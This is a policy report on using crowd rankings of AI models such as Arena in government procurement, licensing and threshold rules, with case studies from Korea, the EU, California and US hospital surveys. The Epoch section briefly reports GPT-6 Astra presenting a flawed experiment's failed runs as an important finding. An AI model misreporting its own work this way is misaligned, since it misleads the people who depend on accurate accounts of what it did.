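With a rule for ties, the tax office can tell when two scores really differ. Procurement law determines whether the office may act on that difference. The law varies between countries, but its requirements for any evidence are much the same. The buyer must announce its criteria before bids arrive, choose criteria that relate to what it is buying, apply them to every bidder in the same way, and keep records that a losing bidder can challenge.

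### American and European rules

A US statute requires federal agencies to judge proposals solely on the factors listed in the solicitation, the document that invites bids. Since 2025 the government has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its main purchasing rulebook, to remove most of what Congress doesn't require. The rewrite shouldn't weaken this rule, because it is set by statute.

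A company that loses a bid can protest to the Government Accountability Office, and a common complaint is that the agency used a criterion it never announced. The complaint can fail, because evaluators may consider anything that a stated factor logically covers. Suppose the tax office announced that it would judge the quality of written answers, and an evaluator gave a bid credit for ranking fifth on Arena. If a losing company protested, the office would have to argue that Arena votes on poems and travel plans are evidence of how well a model writes tax letters.

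The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires award criteria to relate to the contract and to allow the buyer to check bidders' claims. Buyers must also normally publish the weight of each criterion. The European Commission planned to propose a replacement in 2026, but the 2014 rules apply until a new law takes effect.

The directive also has rules for outside labels, such as environmental certificates. A buyer may require a label only if its criteria are relevant, objective and verifiable, if interested groups could take part in setting them, and if any company can apply. The applicant must not have decisive influence over the body behind the label, and the buyer must accept equivalent labels. A ranking isn't a label, but these conditions are a fair guide to how EU law treats outside evidence. Arena would probably meet the condition on influence, since developers pay it but don't control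 it. It would have difficulty meeting the conditions on relevance and on interested groups' part in setting the rules.

### Excluding bidders, awarding points and finding candidates

Excluding a bidder because of its model's rank would be the hardest use of a ranking to defend. US agencies may restrict competition only as far as their needs require. The tax office needs good letters, and a model outside the top thirty might write them. In the EU, the criteria for screening companies cover matters such as finances and experience, while a rank describes a product.

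Awarding points for rank is easier to make lawful in principle, because the office can announce the rule and its weight in advance, but the office would have more trouble applying the rule equally. For example, a small company might adapt an open model to tax correspondence and sell the result as a service that has never appeared on Arena. The office would have to either give that bid no points or use the score of the original model, which may write quite different letters.

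A public buyer takes little legal risk by using a ranking for market research before the competition starts, as long as other suppliers can still bid. The buyer should record what it looked at, because a narrow search can affect who hears about the contract.

### What the US budget office asks agencies to do

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells federal agencies buying AI to research the market thoroughly and, where appropriate, to look for companies new to government. A ranking can help with that, but it will also list foreign models, and the memo makes it policy to favour American ones.

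Once proposals arrive, agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions". Contracts must also let agencies keep evaluating the product. For their own evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined, which should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to the data in real use. Arena's data meets none of these conditions, because its visitors choose the prompts, developers receive many of them, and few are about tax.

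A second memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), covers language models in particular. It requires agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which often include benchmark scores. According to a footnote, agencies may use these disclosures to evaluate offers if the solicitation includes relevant factors. The same condition presumably applies to crowd rankings, which neither memo mentions.

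The second memo also requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete. A high Arena rank is poor evidence that a model does this, because Arena's voters slightly prefer answers without tentative wording.

Hickok (2026) criticised the second memo for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. This is a point in favour of outside rankings, because vendors choose which of their own results to show, while Arena publishes both good and bad scores for released models. But an agency that runs its own tests of the product doesn't have to rely on either.

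In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, made such tests easier by launching USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies before buying. An agency can give each model the same task from its own work and compare the answers. The platform covers only the models the administration has added, so an agency still has to look elsewhere for specialised products.

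### User opinions in South Korea's national AI contest

South Korea has counted both a private company's scores and users' opinions towards an official decision. Its science ministry runs a contest to develop a national AI model and gives computing power to the teams that pass each round. Like a buyer, the ministry had to compare models fairly, although it is awarding support rather than buying a product.

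Four teams entered the second round: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and the startup Motif Technologies. As Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, the ministry allotted up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' evaluations. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Intelligence Index, a set of nine fixed tests run by the private company Artificial Analysis. The other 15 came from a Korean state agency's test.

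The users included professionals and members of the public. The ministry recruited 200 members of the public to try all four models over four days, and matched them to the population by sex and age, from teenagers to people in their sixties (안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*).

Motif scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31), but the ministry eliminated it in August 2026. The table compares Motif's points, from 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, with the average of the other three teams, calculated from the ministry's overall averages.

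| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| Experts | 35 | 27.1 | 29.4 |
| Users | 25 | 14.1 | 18.8 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

(The last column doesn't add up exactly because the ministry rounded its averages.)

The users' scores determined who was eliminated. Without those scores, Motif would have had 51.7 points and the other three would have averaged about 51, so at least one of the three would have finished below Motif.

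Unlike in a crowd preference ranking, the ministry chose the users and organised the test for this decision, which avoided several of the problems with Arena's voters. The ministry still had trouble explaining the result. It first announced only averages and the gaps between the best and worst teams. Motif then filed an objection and asked for detailed scores and criteria, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry published the teams' scores that evening.

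The ministry's best defence was that it had published the weights beforehand and the companies had agreed to them. An official said the review of Motif's objection would focus on whether the procedure and form of the evaluation had been unfair (서 (2026), in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). Such a review gives a losing company little chance to argue that its model is better.

Motif also complained that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about 4 points in the evaluation. The ministry seems to have multiplied each index score by about a quarter, because the index was worth 25 points out of 100. Many tenders instead give the best bid full marks and the others a proportional share. Under that method, Motif would have received all 25 points for the index and LG about 16.5. Motif's total would then have been 78.9 and LG's about 77.6, and LG would have been eliminated instead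 of Motif. A tender that uses an outside score therefore has to publish the conversion formula as well as the weight.

The index also became a target. The American data company AfterQuery said it was the "sole data partner" for Motif's model, and highlighted the model's results on several benchmarks, including two that count towards the index. Motif's chief executive said the data was meant to improve the model's general ability to carry out tasks, and that this improvement raised the scores (서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업*). No one has established any cheating. The index tests only English, and Motif came last on the Korean agency's test, so a high place on the index was limited evidence about a model meant for Korea.

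이, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, thinks the ministry was right to cap the index at 25 points, and argues that an outside score should count for at most 20% to 30%. He is less happy with the other parts, including the 35 points that ten experts controlled through written assessments that were hard to reproduce. He wants the state to measure usability by how often a model completes a repeatable task, which would also give a losing team something specific to check.

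### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

A ranking always has a winner, even when no model on it is good enough for the job. The research organisation Epoch AI avoided this problem by giving models tasks from its own work and marking the results by the standards it applies to employees. The first round, in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

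The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with word limits so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

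The test could also show when a model was ready for a task. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes Epoch's November tests of newer versions. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's general benchmark index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task. An organisation that relied on the index would have thought the two leaders were interchangeable, and might have thought they were ready to work alone.

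Another test from the same month ranked them in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. They left out government to focus on the fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. Both results can be right because the tests used different tasks.

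Even within one index, the best model overall may not be the best for a particular buyer. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A ministry buying a coding assistant should care more about the software engineering scores.

The tax office can't use Epoch's results to choose a model, because 11 tasks from a research organisation are weak evidence of how well a model would handle tax letters. Epoch also compared real work with a benchmark index, not a crowd ranking. But an Arena score is also an average over other people's tasks, so the office has the same reason to run its own test.

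### A blind trial at the tax office

Suppose the tax office wants a model to draft replies to taxpayers. It first tells the suppliers of models in Arena's top two tie bands about the contract. In late November, those bands included the whole top ten. The office also publishes an open notice. Four companies bid, including a small firm whose model isn't on Arena.

The office then checks how each supplier would store and protect taxpayers' details. Under Vought's first memo, a US agency's contract must also forbid the supplier from using the agency's non-public data to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's consent. One bidder won't accept these terms and drops out.

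For the trial, staff choose 200 past letters and remove the names. Most are routine, but 40 are hard, either because the law is unclear or because the writer asks for someone else's information. Each of the three remaining models answers all 200. The office adds the replies its staff originally sent, to compare the models with its present service. Software puts the answers in the same layout and shuffles them, and two tax inspectors each mark every answer as correct or not, with a written reason. At five minutes per answer, marking takes the inspectors a combined 133 hours or so.

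Before seeing any bids, the office announced that a model must get at least 180 letters right, and that the cheapest model to do so would win. The results might look like this:

| Source of the replies | Place on Arena | Correct letters out of 200 | Yearly price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | First tie band | 170 | $400,000 |
| Model B | Second tie band | 190 | $250,000 |
| Model C | Not ranked | 188 | $120,000 |
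| The office's staff | – | 192 | – |

Model A fails, and of the other two, Model C wins because it is cheaper. B got two more letters right than C, but that is weak evidence that B is better. The comparison depends only on the letters that one model got right and the other got wrong. If B got seven right that C got wrong, and C got five right that B got wrong, chance could easily explain the difference. Between C and A, the split might be 25 to 7 in C's favor, which would rarely happen by chance.

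These results are made up, and the top-ranked model might well win a real trial. But the office could defend its decision either way. If Model A's supplier complained, the office could show the supplier the 30 letters its model got wrong and the inspectors' reasons. The office could also have decided to buy nothing if no model had reached 180.

The office could also ask a panel of taxpayers to judge clarity. It should be wary of using an AI model to do the marking, since Hong and Arena both found that models favour their own output.

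A trial of this size still misses rare failures. If Model C never revealed confidential information in 200 letters, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 67. The office would need staff to check replies after the purchase, especially at first.

Suppliers may also learn from the test, because a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can see the letters as they arrive. The office can keep the marking guide secret and use new letters each time. Or it can run the trial on its own systems, an option Vought asks US agencies to consider. Small offices that can't spare 133 hours could share tests, using software such as the French state's EvalAP.

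### Checking the version that arrives

The office should test the exact product it will receive, because the version on Arena may be different. Governments often buy models through resellers or as part of a software package. The sellers may add their own instructions, filters or training, any of which can change the model's answers. Vought's second memo lets US agencies ask for details of such changes when they need more than the basic documents.

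Korean experts raised a similar problem after the second round of the national contest. A vice president at the company 나라지식정보 pointed out that users' opinions of a model also depend on its interface and the outside tools connected to it. He recommended recording which version and system the users had tried, so that others could repeat the test (서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*).

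The product can also change after the contract starts. Vought encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier introduces it, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short. The tax office could write its own trial into the contract. The supplier of Model C would give notice before changing versions, and the inspectors would mark the new version's answers to 200 fresh letters, which would take about 33 hours. If the new version got fewer than 180 right, the office would keep the old one.

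## Whether a ranking can serve in licensing or threshold rules

A tax office can try a model before buying it, but a legislature often has to define which models a law covers before anyone outside the company that developed them has used them. Most laws about advanced AI use a compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

### Why laws count computation

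*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how to draft laws for these models, explains the appeal of thresholds based on training compute. Compute is a single number that outsiders can check, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. Capabilities are harder to measure, usually impossible before the model exists.

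In practice, regulators mostly take the developer's word for the compute figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to verify it.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government had to raise the limit repeatedly, and eventually the measure became useless. An AI threshold can become too high as well as too low. It becomes too low because leading models use more and more training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the amount has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months, so a limit that once covered only the leading models soon covers many ordinary ones.

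Some very capable models can stay under the limit. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and letting a model use far more computation when it answers. None of the laws it surveys attaches any duty to the computation a model uses to answer.

Some legislators have added a capability threshold as a second safeguard. Crowd rankings have one advantage for setting such a threshold, because their scores have no maximum and so models can't reach the top of the scale as they can on a fixed benchmark.

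### Article 51 and Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets out which general-purpose models have "systemic risk", and Article 55 gives their developers extra duties. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent to such a model. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the definition is relative, like an Arena score. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

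For its own decisions, the Commission must consider the criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024). These are the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, the model's reach in the EU market, and its number of registered end-users. The Act presumes that a model has high reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

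A crowd ranking could count as one of the evaluations, since nothing in the list rules it out. But according to one of the EU AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. Arena's scores are fair evidence of general ability but poor evidence of risk, because voters rarely see a model's dangerous capabilities. The scores also add little information about popularity, because the Act already counts users directly.

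The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, mainly to delay its rules for high-risk uses. The amending text in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026) changes nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so it leaves Article 51 unchanged. The amendments took effect on 27 July and didn't suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

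The Commission can also change the threshold or add benchmarks without a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in September, according to *Beyond Training*.

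An internal Commission note made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026 but gave the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A crowd ranking might count under those criteria.

### California's benchmark test

The version of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models, that the state Senate passed in May 2024 would have written benchmarks into a legal threshold. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a model trained above that limit "in 2024". The drafters wanted the law to keep working as training became more efficient.

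An official could have argued that Arena was one of those benchmarks, but the standard would have been hard to apply. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, which appeared after the bill failed, the most capable models of the time had used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, half the limit, so there may have been no 2024 model to compare with. The test also depended on what a developer could expect from a given amount of compute. People could not have voted on a new model before it was built, though their votes on older models could have informed that expectation.

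After objections that the bill would hold back innovation, the state Assembly replaced the benchmark test with a cost test. To be covered, a newly trained model had to exceed the compute limit and cost more than $100 million to train. This narrowed the bill, because the benchmark test would have brought more models under it and the cost test could only exempt some. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

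A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, applies similar thresholds from January 2027. Neither law uses benchmarks or votes to decide which models it covers, but SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year, so a capability test could return.

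The revenue limit is a kind of popularity measure, but it counts what customers pay, which accountants can check.

### Six benchmarks for the European Commission

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to identify high-impact capabilities. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) recommends six fixed benchmarks and no preference ranking. MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 consist of questions on general knowledge, hard science and competition mathematics, respectively. HumanEval tests the writing of short programs. The other two are shortened versions of SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, and MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering.

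The experts combine the results into one score using principal component analysis. This works as follows:

1. Run many models on every benchmark and put the results in a table.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that all of them have the same average and spread.
3. Find the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Good models tend to do well on everything, so this sum serves as a measure of general ability.
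4. Compare each model's sum with that of a reference model. Any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities.

In an example with 33 models and four benchmarks, the weighted sum accounted for 69% of the variation in results. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the score was 3.27 times the GPQA-diamond result, plus 2.60 times MMLU-Pro, 2.30 times MATH-level-5 and 1.98 times HumanEval, minus 5.25.

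The reference model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below the threshold. Three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond, which has 198 questions, would have put it above. Close cases are therefore as much a problem for a threshold based on fixed benchmarks as for one based on votes. The overall order was fairly stable, though. When the experts left out one benchmark at a time, only about 3% to 4% of pairs of models changed places.

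Most of the six benchmarks have since lost much of their power to separate the best models. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought in 2025 that HumanEval might already be saturated and that MMLU-Pro was close. In their own table, OpenAI's small o3-mini model scored 95% on MATH-level-5 and 97% on HumanEval. By the end of 2025, leading models scored above 90% on GPQA-diamond, and Stanford HAI's 2026 report put the best models near 100% of the human level on SWE-bench Verified. (The study's own definition of saturation is stricter. The top three models must be within one percentage point of the maximum, which a regulator may lower to allow for faulty questions.)

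Saturation matters because the Act refers to the most advanced models, and the reference model therefore has to be replaced as models improve. If GPT-4o stayed the reference, a test that every leading model passes would still separate them from GPT-4o, which gets 44%. The experts thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would already have been a more realistic reference by July 2025, and they recommended updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months.

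Arena would meet some of the experts' criteria for a benchmark, since it is widely known and has no maximum score. But the criteria require every question to be public if developers test their own models, and a developer can't rerun Arena's votes itself. The experts also suggested that a benchmark might be too expensive if it cost more than about $1,000 to run. Paying 1,000 people for one comparison each at HUMAINE's rates would cost more than twice that.

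### What a threshold based on votes would look like

A law couldn't sensibly use a fixed Arena score, such as 1,500 points, as a threshold. That threshold would have covered at most nine models in the table of 18 November 2026. If Arena added 100 points to every score, no predicted win rate would change, but the law would cover more than 150 models.

A rule that compares each model with a reference model avoids this problem. For example, a law could cover any model that leads the reference by at least 100 points. With a 100-point lead, voters should prefer the model to the reference about 64% of the time.

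Some evidence suggests that a licensing or threshold rule based on rankings could be stable. Chen and colleagues found that voters became harsher over time, but when the two models in a pair stayed the same, the stronger one kept winning about as often.

The regulator would have to keep the reference model running, with the same version and settings, so that new models could be compared with it. If the reference has a margin of error of ±5 points and a new model has ±10, a measured lead of 105 points could mean a true lead anywhere from 94 to 116. Lawmakers would need to specify whether a model counts as over the threshold when the threshold falls within that range.

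Setting the line relative to the current leader would be harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena in March 2026 and was 31 points behind the new leader by late November. At that rate, a year of progress is only about 46 points. A line that far below the leader would fall near 30th place, where neighbouring models are a point or two apart. A new model's margin of ±10 points would equal two or three months of progress.

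Votes also arrive late. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 52* and its recital, a developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it. A developer can know this before training ends if the threshold is based on compute, but a threshold based on votes requires thousands of strangers to use the model first. If the developer has released the weights publicly, people may have copied the model long before its score is precise enough to trigger any duties.

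A regulator could ask a closed panel to vote on a model before its release, but it could use the same early access to test the model directly for dangerous capabilities.

### When a low score pays

A bidder for a contract wants a high score, but a developer facing a threshold rule wants a low one because models above the threshold bring extra duties. Fines for neglecting those duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

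Under the present EU rules, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold can argue that the model's capabilities don't present a systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025)). If crowd rankings counted as evidence, a poor rank would help the developer make that argument.

A developer can easily lower a model's score on purpose without making the model less capable. It could give the version on Arena a system prompt that makes the model answer vaguely or refuse more requests, and leave the prompt out for paying customers. Very short answers would also lose votes, though style control would remove much of that effect.

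Low scores can also happen by accident. In the Joint Research Centre example, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of space before answering. The experts noticed this and warned readers.

Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several defences against deliberate low scoring. Regulators could rerun a test themselves and forbid developers to train on the test questions. If a regulator gets a much better result with the same method, the regulator's result should count. They also point out that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation.

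These defences are weaker when the score comes from votes. Someone who reruns a mathematics test can see whether an answer is wrong or missing, while a dull answer from a strong model may look like an ordinary answer from a weak one. To get a fair score, the regulator would have to find better settings and collect thousands of new votes. Concern for reputation deters companies such as OpenAI and Google, which advertise their ranks, but it matters less to a developer that sells to a few businesses or keeps its best model for internal use.

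A threshold could also give rivals a reason to vote dishonestly. A company could vote for a competitor's model to push it above the threshold and trigger extra duties for that competitor.

### Evidence for a licence

The EU doesn't require a licence for general-purpose models. Its nearest equivalent is the conformity assessment that certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, must pass before they go on sale. The 2026 amendments postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety laws.

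*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) criticises the major existing frameworks for neither defining acceptable risk in measurable terms nor specifying how to verify that a system meets the standard. A published ranking would be the wrong substitute for officials who need a number, because it measures crowd preference rather than risk.

Suppose an authority will license a chatbot for medical advice only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. If doctors check 3,000 answers to typical questions and find no dangerous ones, the authority can be about 95% confident that the chatbot meets the standard. (A chatbot that gave a dangerous answer once in 1,000 times would get through 3,000 answers without one only about 5% of the time, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05.) If the authority instead collected 3,000 votes from the public, it would learn roughly where the chatbot ranked among its rivals, but not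 how often it gave dangerous answers. Some voters might prefer a dangerous answer because it was reassuring.

Popularity matters to a licensing authority in one respect. Even a rare failure in a widely used model harms many people, which is a reason to test popular models more strictly. But to estimate the harm, the authority would need the number of users, which a preference score doesn't provide.

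Comparisons of harm can still be useful in licensing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. An authority could likewise require a medical chatbot to give dangerous answers no more often than an approved telephone advice line. The authority should choose the baseline itself, because AI developers currently use different ones, and a company could pick one that makes its model look safe.

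The same paper notes that capability thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk instead of measuring how likely and how severe the harm is. A threshold based on votes would add another proxy on top of that one.

Audits can cover things that don't appear in a model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outsiders assess the safety and security practices of leading developers. Someone voting on a model's answers can't tell whether its developer would notice if the model were stolen. Arena's Alignment Index, which counts unauthorised actions, is closer to what a licensing authority needs than any of the votes, but it covers only models already in use.

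### Using a ranking to decide what to investigate

A ranking could help most with spotting models that are below the compute threshold but perform like those above it. Once someone notices such a model, the Commission can designate it after an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a small company reports training a model with 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Officials could plot the Arena scores of other recent models against their reported compute. If models trained with about that much compute usually score between 1,375 and 1,425 and this one scores 1,480, officials would have a reason to ask why. The company may have found a more efficient way to train, copied abilities from a stronger model, tuned its answers to please voters, or reported too little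 compute. The score alone can't show which of these explanations is correct.

A cross-check like this would be useful because the system depends heavily on what developers report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which several organisations and researchers warned that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

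The Commission's AI Office has had the power to follow up such a lead since 2 August 2026. It can request documents and obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, according to WSGR Data Advisor. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). If the lead is wrong, the company loses some time answering questions but doesn't lose a licence or pay a fine.

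The office could make it harder for developers to stay just below the score that triggers a request by not publishing an exact figure. It could also check Arena's agent rankings as well as the main text ranking. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation, so a surprisingly strong agent result might be a better lead than a high chat score.

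Regulators should never end an inquiry because a model has a low score or no score. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a model that designs proteins, as posing systemic risk, although its training took only 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. ESM3 doesn't chat, so Arena voters would not come across it, and officials would have to learn about such a model from biologists.

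## What happened when regulators relied on ratings

No government appears to have bought, licensed or regulated an AI model because of its place in a crowd preference ranking. But governments have used ratings by patients and students in official decisions, and researchers have tested whether restaurant reviews could guide health inspectors. US financial rules also relied for decades on credit ratings, which come from experts but raise the same worry about who pays the rater.

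### Patient surveys and hospital pay

Every month, American hospitals survey a random sample of adults who have recently gone home. The survey, HCAHPS, belongs to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older and disabled people. According to CMS's *HCAHPS Fact Sheet* (2024), 22 of the survey's questions ask whether or how often something happened during the patient's stay. CMS has published the results since 2008.

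The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) requires hospitals to survey patients drawn at random from each month's discharges, so a hospital can't survey only those who seemed happy. Hospitals also can't sample to fill quotas or stop surveying for the year once 300 people have answered.

CMS then adjusts each hospital's scores for its patients' age, education, main language and other characteristics. Suppose older patients give top marks 10 percentage points more often than younger ones for the same care. A hospital where 80% of patients are older would then score 3 points higher than an equally good hospital where 50% are (0.3 × 10). The adjustment removes those 3 points. CMS also adjusts for the survey method, because people may answer differently on the phone and on paper.

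The survey isn't especially precise. If 70% of 300 patients give a hospital top marks, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Arena collects far more than 300 votes on most models, but its voters are volunteers, while the survey randomly samples the patients a hospital treated.

Since the early 2010s, a small part of each hospital's Medicare payment has depended on its survey results. *Patient hospital experience improved modestly* (Papanicolas, Figueroa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the survey made up 25% of a score that affected 1.75% of payments. That comes to about 0.44%, or $440,000 for a hospital that receives $100 million from Medicare.

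To find out whether the money improved patients' experience, the researchers followed 3,452 hospitals from 2008 to 2014. Over that time, the share of patients who rated their hospital 9 or 10 out of 10 rose from 64.3% to 70.9%. Most of the improvement came before the payments began. The researchers also compared the 3,033 hospitals in the payment scheme with 419 outside it:

| Yearly rise in top ratings | Before payments began | After payments began |
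|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the scheme | 1.51 points | 0.56 points |
| Hospitals outside it | 1.28 points | 0.47 points |

Progress slowed by about the same amount in hospitals inside and outside the scheme, so there was no sign that the payments helped. Even the hospitals that had started with the worst ratings showed no clear benefit. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals outside the scheme were mostly small rural ones, but the result held when the researchers matched similar hospitals.

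The study suggests the rewards may have been too small to change behaviour. Another possibility is that publishing the scores had already prompted hospitals to make the easy improvements. If so, a public body could get much of a ranking's benefit by publishing it without attaching money. The study can't confirm this because it had no comparison group of hospitals whose scores were unpublished.

Papanicolas and colleagues also note that hospitals with good survey scores tend to do well on other measures of quality, including some health outcomes. This supports the view that people's opinions can be evidence of more than their own satisfaction. But the patients had spent days in the hospital they were rating, so the finding may not extend to someone who has read two answers from a chatbot.

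### The pain questions

The survey used to ask patients how well the hospital had controlled their pain. Doctors complained that this pressured them to prescribe more drugs, since a patient refused a strong painkiller may give the hospital a bad score. In November 2016, CMS decided to remove the pain questions from the payment formula. CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence" that the questions had affected prescribing, but wanted to eliminate any financial pressure to overprescribe.

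A tax office would have a similar problem if it rewarded a chatbot for pleasing people who ask about their neighbours' income. CMS could remove the troublesome questions and keep the rest, but an Arena vote is a single choice between two answers, so nobody can remove the part that rewards a model for granting a request it should refuse.

CMS also gives hospitals much more warning of changes than Arena gives developers. It began reviewing the survey in 2019, tested changes in 2021, invited public comments, and introduced the new version in January 2025. CMS's *HCAHPS and Hospital VBP* (2024) listed which survey measures would count towards payment in each year up to 2030. But a ranking of AI models would be useless if it took six years to revise its method, as this survey did.

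### Lawsuits over half a star

Medicare's private insurance plans also get ratings, from one star to five. CMS bases the ratings on up to 43 measures, according to its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026). Some measures come from member surveys, and others from sources such as medical records and test calls to insurers' phone lines.

The ratings started as a guide for people choosing a plan, but they now also affect how much the government pays. An insurer that bids to cover people for less than a set amount receives part of the difference, which it must spend on its members. A plan with at least 4.5 stars receives 70%, one with 3.5 or 4 stars receives 65%, and one with fewer receives 50%. If the set amount is $1,000 per member a month and a plan with 100,000 members bids $900, going from 3 stars to 3.5 would be worth $15 per member a month, or $18 million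 a year. A plan with 4 or more stars also gets a higher set amount, and one that stays below 3 stars for three years can lose its contract.

CMS calculates the ratings in three steps:

1. It scores every plan on every measure.
2. It sorts the scores on each measure into five groups and gives each group a number of stars. The scores that divide the groups are called cut points. For example, one measure for 2024 was the share of diabetes patients who took their medicine as prescribed. A plan needed 87% for four stars and 91% for five.
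3. It averages the stars across all the measures, giving some more weight than others, and rounds to the nearest half star.

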